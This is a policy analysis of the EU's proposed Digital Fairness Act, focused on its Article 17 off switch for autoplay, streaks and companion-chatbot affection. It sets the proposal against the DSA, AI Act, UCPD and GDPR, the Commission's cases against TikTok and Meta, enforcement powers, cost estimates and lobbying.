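Suppose both proposals become law as published. Lena is 14 and Marco is 19, and both want to use the same short-video app and companion chatbot.

Lena's father has to set up a mini account for her. He approves her contacts, and the app stops after an hour a day. Clips do not autoplay, and the feed has real breaks. The app suggests football and drawing because she chose those subjects, and it may not base suggestions on how long she watches a clip unless someone turns that setting on. Because the provider knows her age, it cannot show her ads based on profiling. Article 17 also gives her an off switch, but the KIDS Act leaves little for it to turn off.

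Marco confirms that he is over 18 and gets the full version of the app. Autoplay, the endless feed and the streak counter are on until he finds the settings to turn them off. Turning them off will probably not change how the app chooses his videos. If he skips the age check and the app cannot estimate his age, he gets a version much like the one a 17-year-old gets.

Marco's companion chatbot greets him by saying it missed him. Article 17 lets him switch this behaviour off, but he first has to realise that he wants to. For Lena, who is a minor, the companion is off by default. If somebody turns it on, it is still not allowed to act as her human friend, so it is unclear what a companion app could offer her. She can use a general assistant for homework without a mini account, but that assistant must also follow the rules for minors.

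If Parliament and the Council adopted only the DFA, Lena would be in almost the same position as Marco. She could open an account if the app's terms and national law allowed it, and autoplay and the companion's affection would be on by default for her too. The ban on loot boxes would still protect her, and the app could not show her advertising based on profiling if she had given her real age. If she had claimed to be 19, the company could treat her as an adult until it had good reason to know otherwise.

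## What existing EU law already covers

In the 2025 consultation, Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies told the Commission that EU law already addresses the harms the DFA targets. Goutbeek, an AI fellow at the European Policy Centre (EPC), a Brussels think tank, disagrees but concedes that the argument has "surface appeal", since the DSA already bans manipulative interfaces and the UCPD bans businesses from misleading consumers. In *A necessary safeguard or unnecessary duplication?*, the Irish law firm A&L Goodbody (2026) adds data protection law to the list. The firm also disputes the Commission's view that no EU law deals directly with addictive design, arguing that the largest platforms must already consider whether their services stimulate behavioural addictions.

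The companies have a good practical point. If authorities have been slow to use their powers, another law would give them more to enforce without making them act faster. A video platform would also have to defend the same autoplay button under several laws at once. The Commission is already pursuing TikTok and Meta over features that Article 17 covers, so lawmakers could wait for the outcome before adding rules. But this argument holds only if current law covers the services and features in question.

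### Manipulative interfaces under the DSA

Article 25 of the DSA forbids online platforms to design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. An online platform here is a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public at their request, such as a social network or marketplace. The ban does not apply to businesses with fewer than 50 employees and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million.

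Article 25(2) also exempts practices "covered by" the UCPD or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. If "covered" means every practice these laws regulate, the ban applies to almost nothing, since most of what a commercial platform does to keep its users is a commercial practice. If it means only practices these laws prohibit, the ban still applies to manipulative designs that consumer law allows. The Commission seems to prefer a narrow exception. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for selling blue check marks that misled users about which accounts were verified, a practice that consumer law could arguably have covered too.

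The DFA would make the carve-out more important. It would treat continued use as a transactional decision, so consumer law would clearly cover designs that keep people scrolling, and a platform could argue that Article 25 of the DSA no longer covers them. Users would lose little protection, because Article 10 of the DFA would cover the same designs, but a company under investigation could claim that the Commission had chosen the wrong law. Albert, Sax and Helberger had asked lawmakers to prevent such disputes by clarifying how the DSA and consumer law fit together.

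### Minors and systemic risks

Under Article 28 of the DSA, platforms that minors can use must ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. The Commission's guidelines on this duty recommend turning off several addictive features for minors, but they are not binding and do not cover adults.

Adults have to rely on Articles 34 and 35, which bind only the largest services. The Commission can designate a platform or search engine as "very large" if 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people, visits it monthly (Peers, 2026). At least once a year, the company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service, including serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental wellbeing. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The measures listed in Article 35 include changes to the service's design and recommendation system.

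These duties are broader than Article 17 in one respect, because they clearly cover personalised recommendation, which published accounts of Article 17 do not mention. But they are much less specific. A platform may choose how to reduce a risk, and neither article gives users a right to turn anything off.

### The findings against TikTok and Meta

The Commission opened its first DSA investigation into TikTok in February 2024. Two years later, it preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how the app's addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations, could harm users. It also preliminarily found that the company had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*,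 2026).

The Commission also found TikTok's safeguards inadequate. Users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools, and parents needed time and skill to set up the parental controls. TikTok's internal documents from the Kentucky lawsuit support the criticism of the screen-time tools.

The Commission said TikTok would have to change the basic design of its service. It suggested effective screen-time breaks (including at night), a different recommendation system, and disabling infinite scroll "over time", which could mean after a long session or in stages over several months. The Commission said it had examined TikTok's internal data and documents, reviewed the scientific research and interviewed experts on behavioural addiction. Stokel-Walker reports that TikTok denied the findings and promised to challenge them "through every means available".

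A preliminary finding is a formal accusation. The company may read the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. The Commission can then adopt a non-compliance decision and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The company can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding instead of adopting a non-compliance decision.

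Meta faced a similar accusation on 10 July. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) lists the same four types of feature and criticises Meta's time limits for teenagers as easy to dismiss. The proposed remedy is more specific. The Commission wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default.

The Commission later made two further findings against TikTok. Euronews' *EU finds TikTok failed to keep children's accounts private from adults* (2026) reports that in July the Commission objected to the app's privacy settings for children. On 6 November it objected to the "For You" feed, which recommends more of whatever a user interacts with. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes" of repeated videos about sadness, isolation or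 body image. TikTok called this finding "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, sees implications beyond TikTok for every very large platform with a similar feed. The Commission has also been investigating the shopping platform Shein since February 2026, partly over rewards that may make shopping addictive, but an investigation comes before a preliminary finding.

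By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a final decision on addictive design against TikTok or Meta. In its case against X, the fine came about 17 months after the preliminary findings, legal scholar Julian Morgan notes in *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). At that pace, decisions could come in July 2027 for TikTok and December 2027 for Meta, and appeals could add years.

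### Whether the findings would survive in court

Morgan supports action against addictive design but thinks the legal basis for the findings is weak. An authority may punish a company only under a rule clear enough for the company to know in advance what it had to do. The DSA does not define addictive design or mention autoplay and infinite scroll. Article 35(3) allows the Commission to publish guidelines on this risk, but it has not done so. He therefore reads the findings as an opening offer in a negotiation, in which Meta might redesign its apps to avoid years of litigation.

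His objection is stronger against the remedy than against the rest of the case. A company told to reduce risks to mental wellbeing could hardly be surprised that it had to study how long children use its app at night. It could much more plausibly say that it could not have known from the DSA that it had to turn off autoplay for every adult. A court might therefore uphold a fine for a poor risk assessment but reject a demand for particular default settings.

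The companies told the Commission that the DSA already deals with addictive design. If so, the DSA must be able to require changes to that design. A platform can consistently say that the DSA applies and that it has complied. But if the platform then argued in court that the DSA is too vague to require any change to autoplay, it would weaken the case against the DFA.

Under the DSA, the Commission wants autoplay off by default on Instagram and Facebook, but it rejected the same rule for the DFA as too disruptive. This inconsistency can be defended, because the DSA demand follows a long investigation of two very large services, while the DFA would bind every trader. However, it means that merely letting users turn autoplay off would not settle the case against Meta.

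### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act's rules apply in stages. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The test resembles the UCPD's test of material distortion, but the distorted decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban, with the same harm condition, covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

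That condition excludes much of what Article 17 targets. When a companion chatbot begs its user to stay, the user may lose ten minutes, which is not significant harm. Harm can accumulate, so an authority might have a case if months of such appeals foreseeably led to isolation or self-harm. Even then, the provider could argue that the behaviour emerged in training and was not "purposefully" manipulative.

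Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The rule helps customers who might otherwise mistake a sales bot for an employee. It does little to prevent emotional attachment to chatbots, because users of companion apps generally know they are talking to software. Some Replika users felt closer to their companion than to their best friend, even though they knew it wasn't a person.

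Goodwin observed before the Commission's proposal that chatbots face minimal duties under the AI Act unless they explicitly manipulate people. The Act gives users no right to switch off a simulated relationship.

### Whether the DSA regulates chatbots

The DSA regulates some chatbots through the platforms that host them. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X that covers the risks of building the chatbot Grok into the network. Because X is a very large platform, it has to assess the risks of a new function like Grok along with those of the rest of its service.

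A stand-alone chatbot is harder to classify because it writes its own replies and shows them to one person, whereas an online platform spreads users' information to the public. But ChatGPT can also search the web, so the Commission could treat that function as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. At the end of that year, the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it. The special duties, which begin four months after designation, would require OpenAI to assess risks to wellbeing, but a designation limited to search might not cover conversations that don't involve a search.

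Character.AI is a different case because users can publish the characters they create. This looks like spreading a user's information to the public, so that part of the service could be an online platform, though the private conversations that follow probably would not be.

### Data protection law

The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, to use it fairly, and to build data protection into its products. People can object to some kinds of profiling. These rules can limit a feed that infers loneliness from what someone watches, or a companion chatbot that stores a user's medical history. In 2025 the Italian data protection authority fined the company behind Replika €5 million, partly because it had no proper legal basis for using personal data and no effective age checks.

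The GDPR regulates the use of personal data, not the time people spend online. An endless feed in chronological order can keep someone scrolling without a profile of them, and a streak counter needs little more than the date of their last visit. A company could comply fully with data protection law and still give users no way to turn off either feature.

### Four services compared

The gaps and overlaps depend on the kind of business. The table leaves out the UCPD and the GDPR, which apply to all four services, and the KIDS Act, which is not yet law. It assumes that Article 17 has no exemption for small companies.

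| Service | DSA | AI Act | What Article 17 would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large video platform | All the duties described above | Ban on harmful manipulation, if its recommendation system uses AI | A direct right to an off switch |
| Streaming service with its own catalogue | Largely outside | Same as for the platform | A specific rule on autoplay where none exists |
| Small mobile game | Outside, or exempt from Articles 25 and 28 | Ban on harmful manipulation, if it uses AI | An off switch for streaks and similar features |
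| Companion chatbot | Mostly outside, unless it publishes users' characters | Ban on harmful manipulation and duty to disclose | A right to disable the simulated relationship |

#### The video platform

The companies' argument is strongest for a platform with 100 million European users. If the Commission required the platform to turn autoplay off by default under the DSA, and users could turn it on and off at will, the platform would already meet Article 17. If the platform offered only an off switch, it would meet Article 17 but perhaps not the DSA. The duties overlap but don't conflict, since the platform can satisfy both by following the stricter one.

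Duplicate rules could still lead two sets of officials to question the same design. The DFA's rule on profiled advertising avoids this by exempting platforms that the DSA's equivalent rules already bind, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. A full exemption would be wrong for Article 17, because users of the largest platforms would have no switch until the Commission won its cases, while users of small apps would already have one.

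#### The streaming service

A service like Netflix chooses and licenses the films it shows rather than spreading information from its users, so it largely falls outside the DSA. Goodwin lists streaming, video games, dating apps and fitness apps among the services the DSA mostly does not cover. The EU's audiovisual rules protect minors from harmful programmes and regulate advertising, but they don't address autoplay.

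The DSA's design rules don't cover Netflix, the subject of the Chicago study, which is the best experiment on a single feature. The UCPD does apply to streaming services, but an authority would face the same legal uncertainty and problems of proof as with the free video app. The claim that existing law is enough is therefore weak here.

#### The mobile game

Suppose a company of eight people runs a puzzle game that gives players a larger prize for each consecutive day they log in. If players cannot publish anything, the game is not an online platform. If they can share levels they have designed, it probably is one, but the company is small enough to be exempt from Articles 25 and 28.

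The AI Act might apply if the game used AI to choose the prizes. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI, the Commission gives the example of a game that analyses children's behaviour and creates unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. The puzzle game gives everyone the same prizes in the same order, which doesn't need AI. The UCPD prohibits the game's developers from misleading players about the prizes, but no specific rule requires them to let anyone play without the streak.

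Existing law leaves a gap, but filling it would impose a burden. A large platform has lawyers who already prepare DSA risk assessments, while the eight developers would have to assess for the first time whether their prize calendar encourages compulsive use. A binding list of features would therefore help them more than it would help TikTok.

#### The companion chatbot

A chatbot app with two million European users complies with Article 50 of the AI Act if it tells each of them that it is an AI, and with an important part of the GDPR if it obtains valid consent for the data it stores. It can still tell users that it missed them and protest when they leave.

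The UCPD might prohibit the protest as an aggressive practice if the pressure were strong enough, but an authority would have to prove that in each case. Article 17 would let the user stop the protest in the settings, without anyone having to prove significant harm. The gap between what current law requires and what the DFA would add is larger for this service than for the other three. The DFA would also duplicate little of current law, since telling people that they are talking to a machine is different from letting them change how it behaves.

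### Whether better enforcement would be enough

In reply to the companies, Goutbeek argues that enforcement fails because existing law is too complicated to enforce quickly. A company can spend years disputing whether a harm was "significant" or a distortion "material", and release new features in the meantime. Between the start of 2024 and November 2025, the Commission opened four investigations into TikTok but reached a final decision in only one.

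That one case gives some support to both sides. In April 2024 TikTok launched a rewards programme in France and Spain that gave users points for watching videos, and the Commission opened an investigation. TikTok suspended the programme within days and in August made a binding commitment not to bring it back. Existing law worked quickly there, but the programme was new, and TikTok has much more reason to defend the endless feed on which its main business depends.

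Clear rules should therefore speed up enforcement, since it is easier to prove that an off switch is missing than that a systemic risk has been badly managed. Goutbeek went further and proposed outright bans, including one on AI companions that rely on advertising. He warned that another set of abstract principles would strain enforcement further. Article 17 avoids that problem for the features it names, but a dispute over whether an unnamed feature encourages "compulsive or excessive use" could take as long as one over "significant" harm.

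CERRE accepts part of the companies' argument. It recommended that the DFA fill gaps, and that where the DFA extends existing rules to other businesses, those already complying with the same rules under the DSA or another sector-specific law should count as complying with the DFA. But it also called for a new targeted rule on addictive design. The rule would cover persuasive features that are designed mainly for engagement and create a risk of overuse, and it would require companies to provide effective controls and suitable default settings. Apple, TikTok and three other companies supported the project, so its call for new rules is hard to dismiss as hostile to industry, though the companies are not responsible for its conclusions.

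CERRE's idea of mutual compliance works well when two laws require the same thing, but badly for a duty as open as Article 35, because a platform could point to its screen-time reminders and say it had already dealt with the risk. Parliament and the Council could limit the idea to specific measures, so that a platform that had already introduced an adequate switch under the DSA would not need a second one.

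Academic supporters focus more on the services the DSA misses. In Verfassungsblog's *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (2026), Nina Baranowska and Gianclaudio Malgieri point out that Article 34 binds only very large platforms and search engines, although smaller services such as dating apps use the same techniques. They suggest banning some combinations of features and creating a "grey list", which would require companies that use autoplay or endless scrolling to show that they have reduced the risk. A feed, a streak and a stream of notifications can reinforce one another, so a user who turns off only one may notice little difference. Article 17 may miss this problem, which the ban on combinations would address.

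When the digital-rights group EDRi (2026) welcomed the TikTok finding, it wrote that the DSA "was designed precisely to address systemic risks of this kind", a statement the companies can quote in their favour. Two weeks later, EDRi argued that existing laws fail to tackle the structural roots of manipulative design. The two statements are compatible because a law can be right for the largest platforms without covering most other services.

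### A new law during a simplification drive

The Commission has promised to reduce the burden of its digital rules and presented a package to do so in November 2025. A year later, it proposed nearly twenty new obligations in the DFA. A&L Goodbody sees this as contradicting the EU's aims of simplifying laws and improving competitiveness. Even Goutbeek, who wants strict rules, accepts that sensible laws can interact badly. For example, the AI Act encourages companies to use sensitive data to test their systems for bias, but the GDPR may leave them without a legal basis for doing so.

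Besides replacing 27 national versions of the UCPD with one text, the DFA would simplify some other rules. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that influencers and other traders who don't sell directly to consumers would no longer have to give a postal address in some advertisements. The general rule on manipulative interfaces would also absorb a separate rule for financial services. These simplifications are modest, and none of them makes addictive design easier to regulate.

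Existing laws also describe similar conduct in different words. Goodwin found "coerce", "deceive", "manipulate", "subvert" and "materially distort" in the rules on dark patterns, and warned that these differences cause confusion and risk parallel enforcement. The DFA's ban on manipulative interfaces reduces the inconsistency by borrowing the DSA's language. Its rules on addictive design also need consistent wording, especially since the DFA and the KIDS Act could end up with different definitions.

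How much the DFA conflicts with simplification depends on the company. A streaming service that operates in every member state may prefer one European rule on autoplay to several national ones. A very large platform gets more rules on top of the DSA, and a small game developer gets its first specific duty. Parliament and the Council could reduce the conflict without giving up the switch by stating how Article 17 relates to Articles 25 and 35 of the DSA, using one definition of addictive design in both new proposals, and accepting the same control as evidence under each law.

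## Enforcement, costs and the path to adoption

Each member state decides who enforces its version of the UCPD. Italy and the Netherlands have consumer authorities that can fine companies, while Germany relies mostly on lawsuits by consumer associations and competitors. In May 2024 the Dutch authority fined Epic Games about €1.1 million for pressuring children into purchases in its game Fortnite. Children elsewhere in the EU played the same game, but the Dutch authority could act only for those in the Netherlands.

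When a company treats consumers unfairly in several countries, national authorities work together under the Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) Regulation of 2017. *Strengthening cross-border enforcement by revising Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC)* (2026), from the European Consumer Centres Network (ECC-Net), calls the regulation the backbone of cross-border public enforcement. The authorities agree on a common position and invite the company to offer commitments. If it refuses, each authority has to act under its own national law. The Commission helps coordinate these actions but cannot enforce the rules itself, as Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) points out.

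The procedure can be slow and mild. In February 2021 BEUC complained that TikTok exposed children to hidden advertising and had unfair terms for its virtual coins. The Irish and Swedish authorities led talks with the company. TikTok promised changes in June 2022 and did not pay a fine.

Authorities also differ in how active they are, and Euroconsumers (2026) blames this for uneven application of the same rules. National authorities also enforce common EU rules on data protection, and *Europe’s Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) reports that in 2024 the German authorities issued 416 fines, the Spanish 281 and the Italian 140, while a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each. Population explains only part of this, since Spain has fewer people than Italy.

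### What the Commission could do itself

In its 2030 Consumer Agenda of November 2025, the Commission promised only to assess whether to centralise enforcement in specific cases, according to SCL's *European Commission presents 2030 Consumer Agenda*. A year later it proposed to investigate and fine companies itself for "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". Under the 2017 regulation, these are infringements that harm consumers in at least two-thirds of the member states, which together have at least two-thirds of the EU's population. If the new regulation keeps that threshold, the Commission could act against a video app that is popular across Europe, but national authorities would still handle an app used mainly in Poland and Czechia. The proposal would also give national authorities deadlines for the main steps of joint cases.

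The Commission needs a directly applicable law to enforce the rules itself, because the Court of Justice has held since 1986 that a directive alone cannot impose duties on a private party. A company that misleads its German customers therefore breaks the German statute that implements the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), and the Commission would have to apply up to 27 such statutes to punish the same conduct across the EU. In April, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *EU mulls change in key consumer protection law to strengthen enforcement* that an official had given direct enforcement as the reason for changing the law's form.

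Central enforcement does not strictly require directly applicable rules, although the Commission calls direct applicability a "legal precondition" for it in the explanatory memorandum. The European Central Bank supervises large banks partly by applying national laws that implement EU directives, and lawmakers could copy this model. But the Commission would then have to prove a single case under many national laws, each with its own case law. If the EU amended directives, as Germany wants, central enforcement would be possible but very cumbersome.

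Central enforcement suits features such as autoplay, which usually work the same way in every country. Zenner and Koomen doubt that the Commission is the right body to do this, because it has to court the foreign governments whose companies it is supposed to police. They want an independent enforcer. Lawmakers could reduce the risk more simply by letting national authorities take over any case the Commission declines.

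### How large the fines could be

The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover under Article 35(6) of the DFA. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the maximum national fine in CPC cases must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the member states concerned, or at least €2 million if the turnover is unknown. Member states may set a higher maximum. These national limits already exist under the UCPD.

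Suppose a video company has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, including €2 billion in the EU, with €900 million of that in France, Germany and Spain combined. Its users can turn off autoplay, but it comes back on every week.

| Who acts | Turnover that counts | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities in France, Germany and Spain | €900 million | At least €36 million |
| Authorities in all 27 member states | €2 billion | At least €80 million in total |
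| The Commission | €10 billion | €600 million |

If the extra viewing earns the company €100 million a year and a case takes three years, the company gains €300 million before any penalty. National fines of €80 million would leave it with a large profit. Even the Commission's maximum fine of €600 million would deter a purely profit-driven company only if it thought the chance of that fine was above 50%. An order early in the case to stop the practice could therefore matter more than a higher percentage cap on fines.

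The €2 million rule is meant for companies whose accounts an authority cannot obtain. A small trader gains nothing by hiding its accounts, because €2 million is more than 4% of turnover for any company with turnover below €50 million in the countries concerned. A company with turnover above that level might benefit from hiding its accounts, unless national law sets a higher ceiling.

### Companies without an office in the EU

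The revised CPC Regulation would require companies from outside the EU to name a legal representative inside it, who would have to cooperate with the Commission and national consumer authorities, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026). Meta and TikTok already have Irish subsidiaries, so the requirement matters more for companies without a European office, such as an app developer in Vancouver that may not answer a consumer authority's letters.

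A representative gives authorities someone to contact but no assets to seize. The DSA has a similar requirement and lets authorities hold the representative liable. Adding such liability to the CPC Regulation would make the requirement more effective, but small developers might then struggle to find anyone willing to represent them.

EuroCommerce, an association of European retailers, goes further in its *Recommendations for the revision of the CPC Regulation* (2026), asking for an EU instrument to limit or suspend market access temporarily. National authorities can already have a website blocked as a last resort. Blocking an app because it lacks an off switch would be extreme, but it may be the only threat that worries a company with no property in Europe.

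### Collective actions by consumers

Since June 2023, qualified consumer organisations have been able to sue on behalf of many people under the Representative Actions Directive, either to stop an unlawful practice or to obtain compensation. The directive covers breaches of the UCPD. References to the UCPD in other laws would count as references to the DFA, so organisations could also sue over a missing off switch.

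Compensation would be hard to win. A court can add up the fees for an unwanted subscription, but time lost to autoplay costs no money and varies by viewer. A court order to change a feature is more realistic, and Bits of Freedom obtained one when it sued Meta over feed settings that did not persist.

Consumer organisations would also benefit from evidence that public investigators collect. Euroconsumers complains that authorities do not have to keep organisations informed about a case, even if an organisation's alert started it. BEUC's *Modernising Consumer Protection Enforcement in the EU* (2025) proposes linking the EU's electronic tools so that data from collective actions could help cross-border investigations. European Consumer Centre Spain (2026) reports that the consumer centres want a closer link between enforcement and refunds. In Article 17 cases, the most useful evidence would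 be the company's own experiments with its features. A court could also use these experiments to estimate how much extra time users spent on the service.

### Parallel cases under the Digital Services Act

Zenner and Koomen count 171 EU digital laws, which 315 bodies enforce under 597 overlapping mandates. They note that TikTok's recommendation system has to comply with four of these laws. The DFA would replace the UCPD, so it would hardly change the number of laws, but would bring many more design decisions under consumer law.

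EU law limits double punishment. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that Italy could not uphold a €5 million consumer-law fine against Volkswagen over its manipulated diesel engines if a German fine of €1 billion for the same conduct had already become final. The Court allows exceptions if, among other conditions, the company could foresee both penalties and the authorities coordinated their cases. The rule doesn't prevent parallel investigations, but the Commission could avoid them by choosing one law at the outset, since it would have the power to fine very large platforms under both.

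The Commission may find it difficult to choose which law to use. According to Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, the DFA would give way to laws such as the DSA and the planned KIDS Act where they overlap. But the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces already gives way to the UCPD, and references to the UCPD would become references to the DFA. Read literally, the DSA and the DFA would each give way to the other, so a platform could object whichever one the Commission used. Lawmakers should add a sentence stating which law takes precedence.

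A platform might also argue that its duty to manage systemic risks under the DSA displaces Article 17. A court should reject this argument if the DFA gives way only to conflicting rules, because the two duties overlap but do not conflict. Christoph Busch, a professor of European business law, gives a more favourable first impression of the proposal as a whole in the statements by him and his colleagues. He finds that the new rules fit well into existing law and fill gaps, for example on AI shopping agents.

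### The estimated benefits and costs

In its announcement, the Commission expects the rules to save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, including the value of lost time. Beijing Business Today's *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (2026) reports that, according to the impact assessment, the rules would prevent €88.4 billion in financial losses between 2025 and 2035. Businesses would spend about €678 million a year on compliance, after the Commission removed double-counted costs. Seyfferth (2026), in *Digitale Fairness*, repeated the €678 million figure two weeks after the proposal came out and attributed it to the Commission.

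The €88.4 billion figure is hard to reconcile with the 2024 Fitness Check, which estimated the total financial harm from online problems at no less than €7.9 billion a year. Spread over the 11 calendar years, €88.4 billion comes to about €8 billion a year, so the DFA would have to prevent all of that harm, even in years before it applied. The impact assessment may use a higher estimate, since the Commission thought the earlier one was probably too low. Alternatively, the figure may be the harm expected without new rules, only part of which the DFA would prevent.

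#### How the value of time affects the total

Economists usually estimate consumer harm by asking a sample of people what problems they have had and how much money and time these cost them. They scale the answers up to the whole population and assume that new rules will prevent a certain share. With *N* people affected, a share *p* of the harm prevented, *m* euros and *h* hours lost per person and a value of *v* euros per hour, the annual benefit is

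*N* × *p* × (*m* + *h* × *v*).

People can report *m* from their bank statements, but the economists have to choose *v*. They might use the average wage, or a lower figure because few people would otherwise have spent the evening earning money.

If the financial savings are €8 billion a year, lost time accounts for the remaining €5.7 billion, or about 40% of the total. If the Commission valued an hour at €10, that €5.7 billion would represent 570 million hours. Valuing the same hours at €5 would reduce the total benefit from €13.7 billion to about €10.9 billion, and valuing them at €20 would raise it to €19.4 billion. Time would account for much less of the total if the €88.4 billion in financial savings arose only after the DFA applied. Spread over the seven years from 2029 to 2035, those savings would average €12.6 billion a year, leaving €1.1 billion for time.

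The estimated 570 million hours amount to 76 minutes a year for each of the EU's 450 million consumers. In the Chicago experiment, turning off autoplay reduced Netflix viewing by 21 minutes a day, or 128 hours a year. If just 1% of EU consumers used an off switch with the same effect, they would save about 575 million hours a year. The estimate is therefore not obviously too high, even though most people keep default settings.

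However, someone who watches an extra episode usually enjoys some of it, so the loss is the value of what they would have done instead, minus that enjoyment. Counting every hour saved at its full value exaggerates the benefit and treats an hour that a viewer regrets the same as one they don't.

Financial savings of €8 billion would be about 12 times the annual compliance cost, so the package's benefits would exceed that cost even if time were worth nothing. The value of time, *v*, matters much more for Article 17, because autoplay and streaks mostly take people's time. The off switch would have almost no benefit if *v* were zero, but it might be among the most valuable parts of the DFA if *v* were the average wage.

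#### What the business costs leave out

The €678 million covers recurring compliance costs. It excludes the initial cost of redesigning apps and websites, as well as the revenue companies would lose because people watched fewer advertisements or left unwanted subscriptions. Some of that revenue is money consumers would save. The comparison with €13.7 billion therefore sets consumers' gains against only part of businesses' losses.

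In the Fitness Check, the Commission estimated that complying with existing consumer law cost businesses no more than €737 million a year. The DFA could nearly double that. The added cost is only about €1.50 a year per EU consumer, but even companies that have never used a dark pattern would have to check their websites against the new rules. The need for these checks is the best argument for complaints about red tape, such as *Digital Fairness Act Risks Adding Unnecessary Red Tape* by the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv.

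### When the rules could apply

Under Article 40, the DFA would apply 12 months after it enters into force. Busch and colleagues write that all its rules will bind companies by 2030 at the latest. That date comes from the website *Digital Fairness Act Timeline*, which made its forecast before the proposal existed, assumed the rules would apply in stages and described its dates as speculative.

The DSA took 23 months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, the DFA would enter into force in October 2028 and users would get their off switch in October 2029, a year later than Goodwin's estimate implies. The AI Act took more than three years. If the DFA took as long, the Parliament elected in June 2029 would have to finish work on it.

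### Positions in Parliament and the Council

The Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) would normally lead on a consumer law like this. It also scheduled a hearing on the CPC revision for February 2026, according to EuroCommerce. If one committee handled both proposals, it would be easier to keep the duties consistent with the powers to enforce them.

In December 2023, the previous Parliament voted 545 to 12 for a resolution that asked for more than the Commission has now proposed. It called for a "right not to be disturbed" that would turn off all attention-seeking features until users chose to activate them. In the current Parliament, the Social Democrats and Greens, who want features off by default, hold only about 190 of 720 seats. They would need many votes from other groups, above all from the largest, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP).

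EPP members have emphasised different concerns. Liesbet Sommen asked why adults should get weaker protection than children. In an earlier debate, reported in *EU Parliament Debates Digital Fairness Act Consultation*, her Spanish colleague Pablo Arias Echeverría stressed the protection of minors and the flood of cheap imports from platforms outside the EU, notably Chinese ones. Members who share his priorities could support strict enforcement and stronger rules for children without wanting autoplay turned off for every adult.

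National governments agree that consumer law has gaps. In conclusions of 26 February 2026, the Council of the EU recognised "the need to address existing regulatory gaps". Delegations had discussed a draft that referred to "possible" gaps, so the final wording is firmer, but it does not commit any government to a regulation or an off switch.

Germany's government has received conflicting advice. In April 2026 an expert commission set up by the economy ministry called for a moratorium on EU digital legislation and advised Berlin not to support the DFA. The government's Advisory Council for Consumer Affairs (SVRV) rejected this advice in *A Moratorium on EU Digital Legislation Is Not a Solution* (2026). Germany reportedly prefers to amend existing directives, a position between the two because it would still allow new consumer rights.

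### Lobbying and pressure from Washington

The campaign against the DFA began long before the proposal. *Addicted to the algorithm* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, draws on a list of 96 lobby meetings about the planned law. The groups count 900 technology lobbyists in Brussels and more than €150 million in lobby spending, but those totals appear to cover the industry's lobbying on all subjects, not just this law.

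European companies have lobbied too. The European Tech Alliance, whose members include Spotify and Booking, told Commission officials in February 2025 that it doubted the need for a DFA. DigitalEurope, which represents Meta and TikTok among others, blamed the problems on poor enforcement rather than gaps in the law. The technology association CCIA made a similar case in October 2026, calling for stronger enforcement of existing rules (Peters, 2026, *Upcoming Digital Fairness Act Risks Duplicating Existing EU Rules, New Explainer Warns*). On publication day, CCIA complained about overlap and red tape (Peters, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*).

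Consumer groups have fewer lobbyists, but they have an unusual ally on enforcement in retailers. Euroconsumers wants the Commission to have direct powers, and EuroCommerce supports a stronger Commission mandate for certain EU-wide infringements. Honest shops lose sales to foreign competitors that break the rules. In a joint statement on 12 November, Ecommerce Europe, EuroCommerce and Independent Retail Europe also asked lawmakers to avoid new burdens on businesses that already comply. BEUC and ECC-Net had called for closer cooperation in enforcement in June, in *Now is the time to strengthen cooperation* (2026). The CPC revision could therefore attract a broader majority than Article 17, and lawmakers might give the Commission strong enforcement powers while weakening the duties it would enforce.

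Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl predicted that supporters of US President Donald Trump would join the opposition. The US government's reaction to the DSA is the best guide to how it might respond. In December 2025, after the Commission fined X, the US trade representative named European companies, including Spotify and SAP, as possible targets of retaliation. The government also barred the former commissioner Thierry Breton and four campaigners from entering the country.

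The Commission can defend the DFA against a charge of discrimination more easily than the DSA's special duties, which apply mostly to American platforms. Article 17 would cover Spotify and a Finnish game studio equally. But the largest fines would probably still fall on American companies, because they have the highest turnover and the most users across the EU. Central enforcement would also make the Commission the obvious target for pressure in those cases. A foreign government would find it harder to press 27 national authorities, although those authorities could impose much smaller fines.
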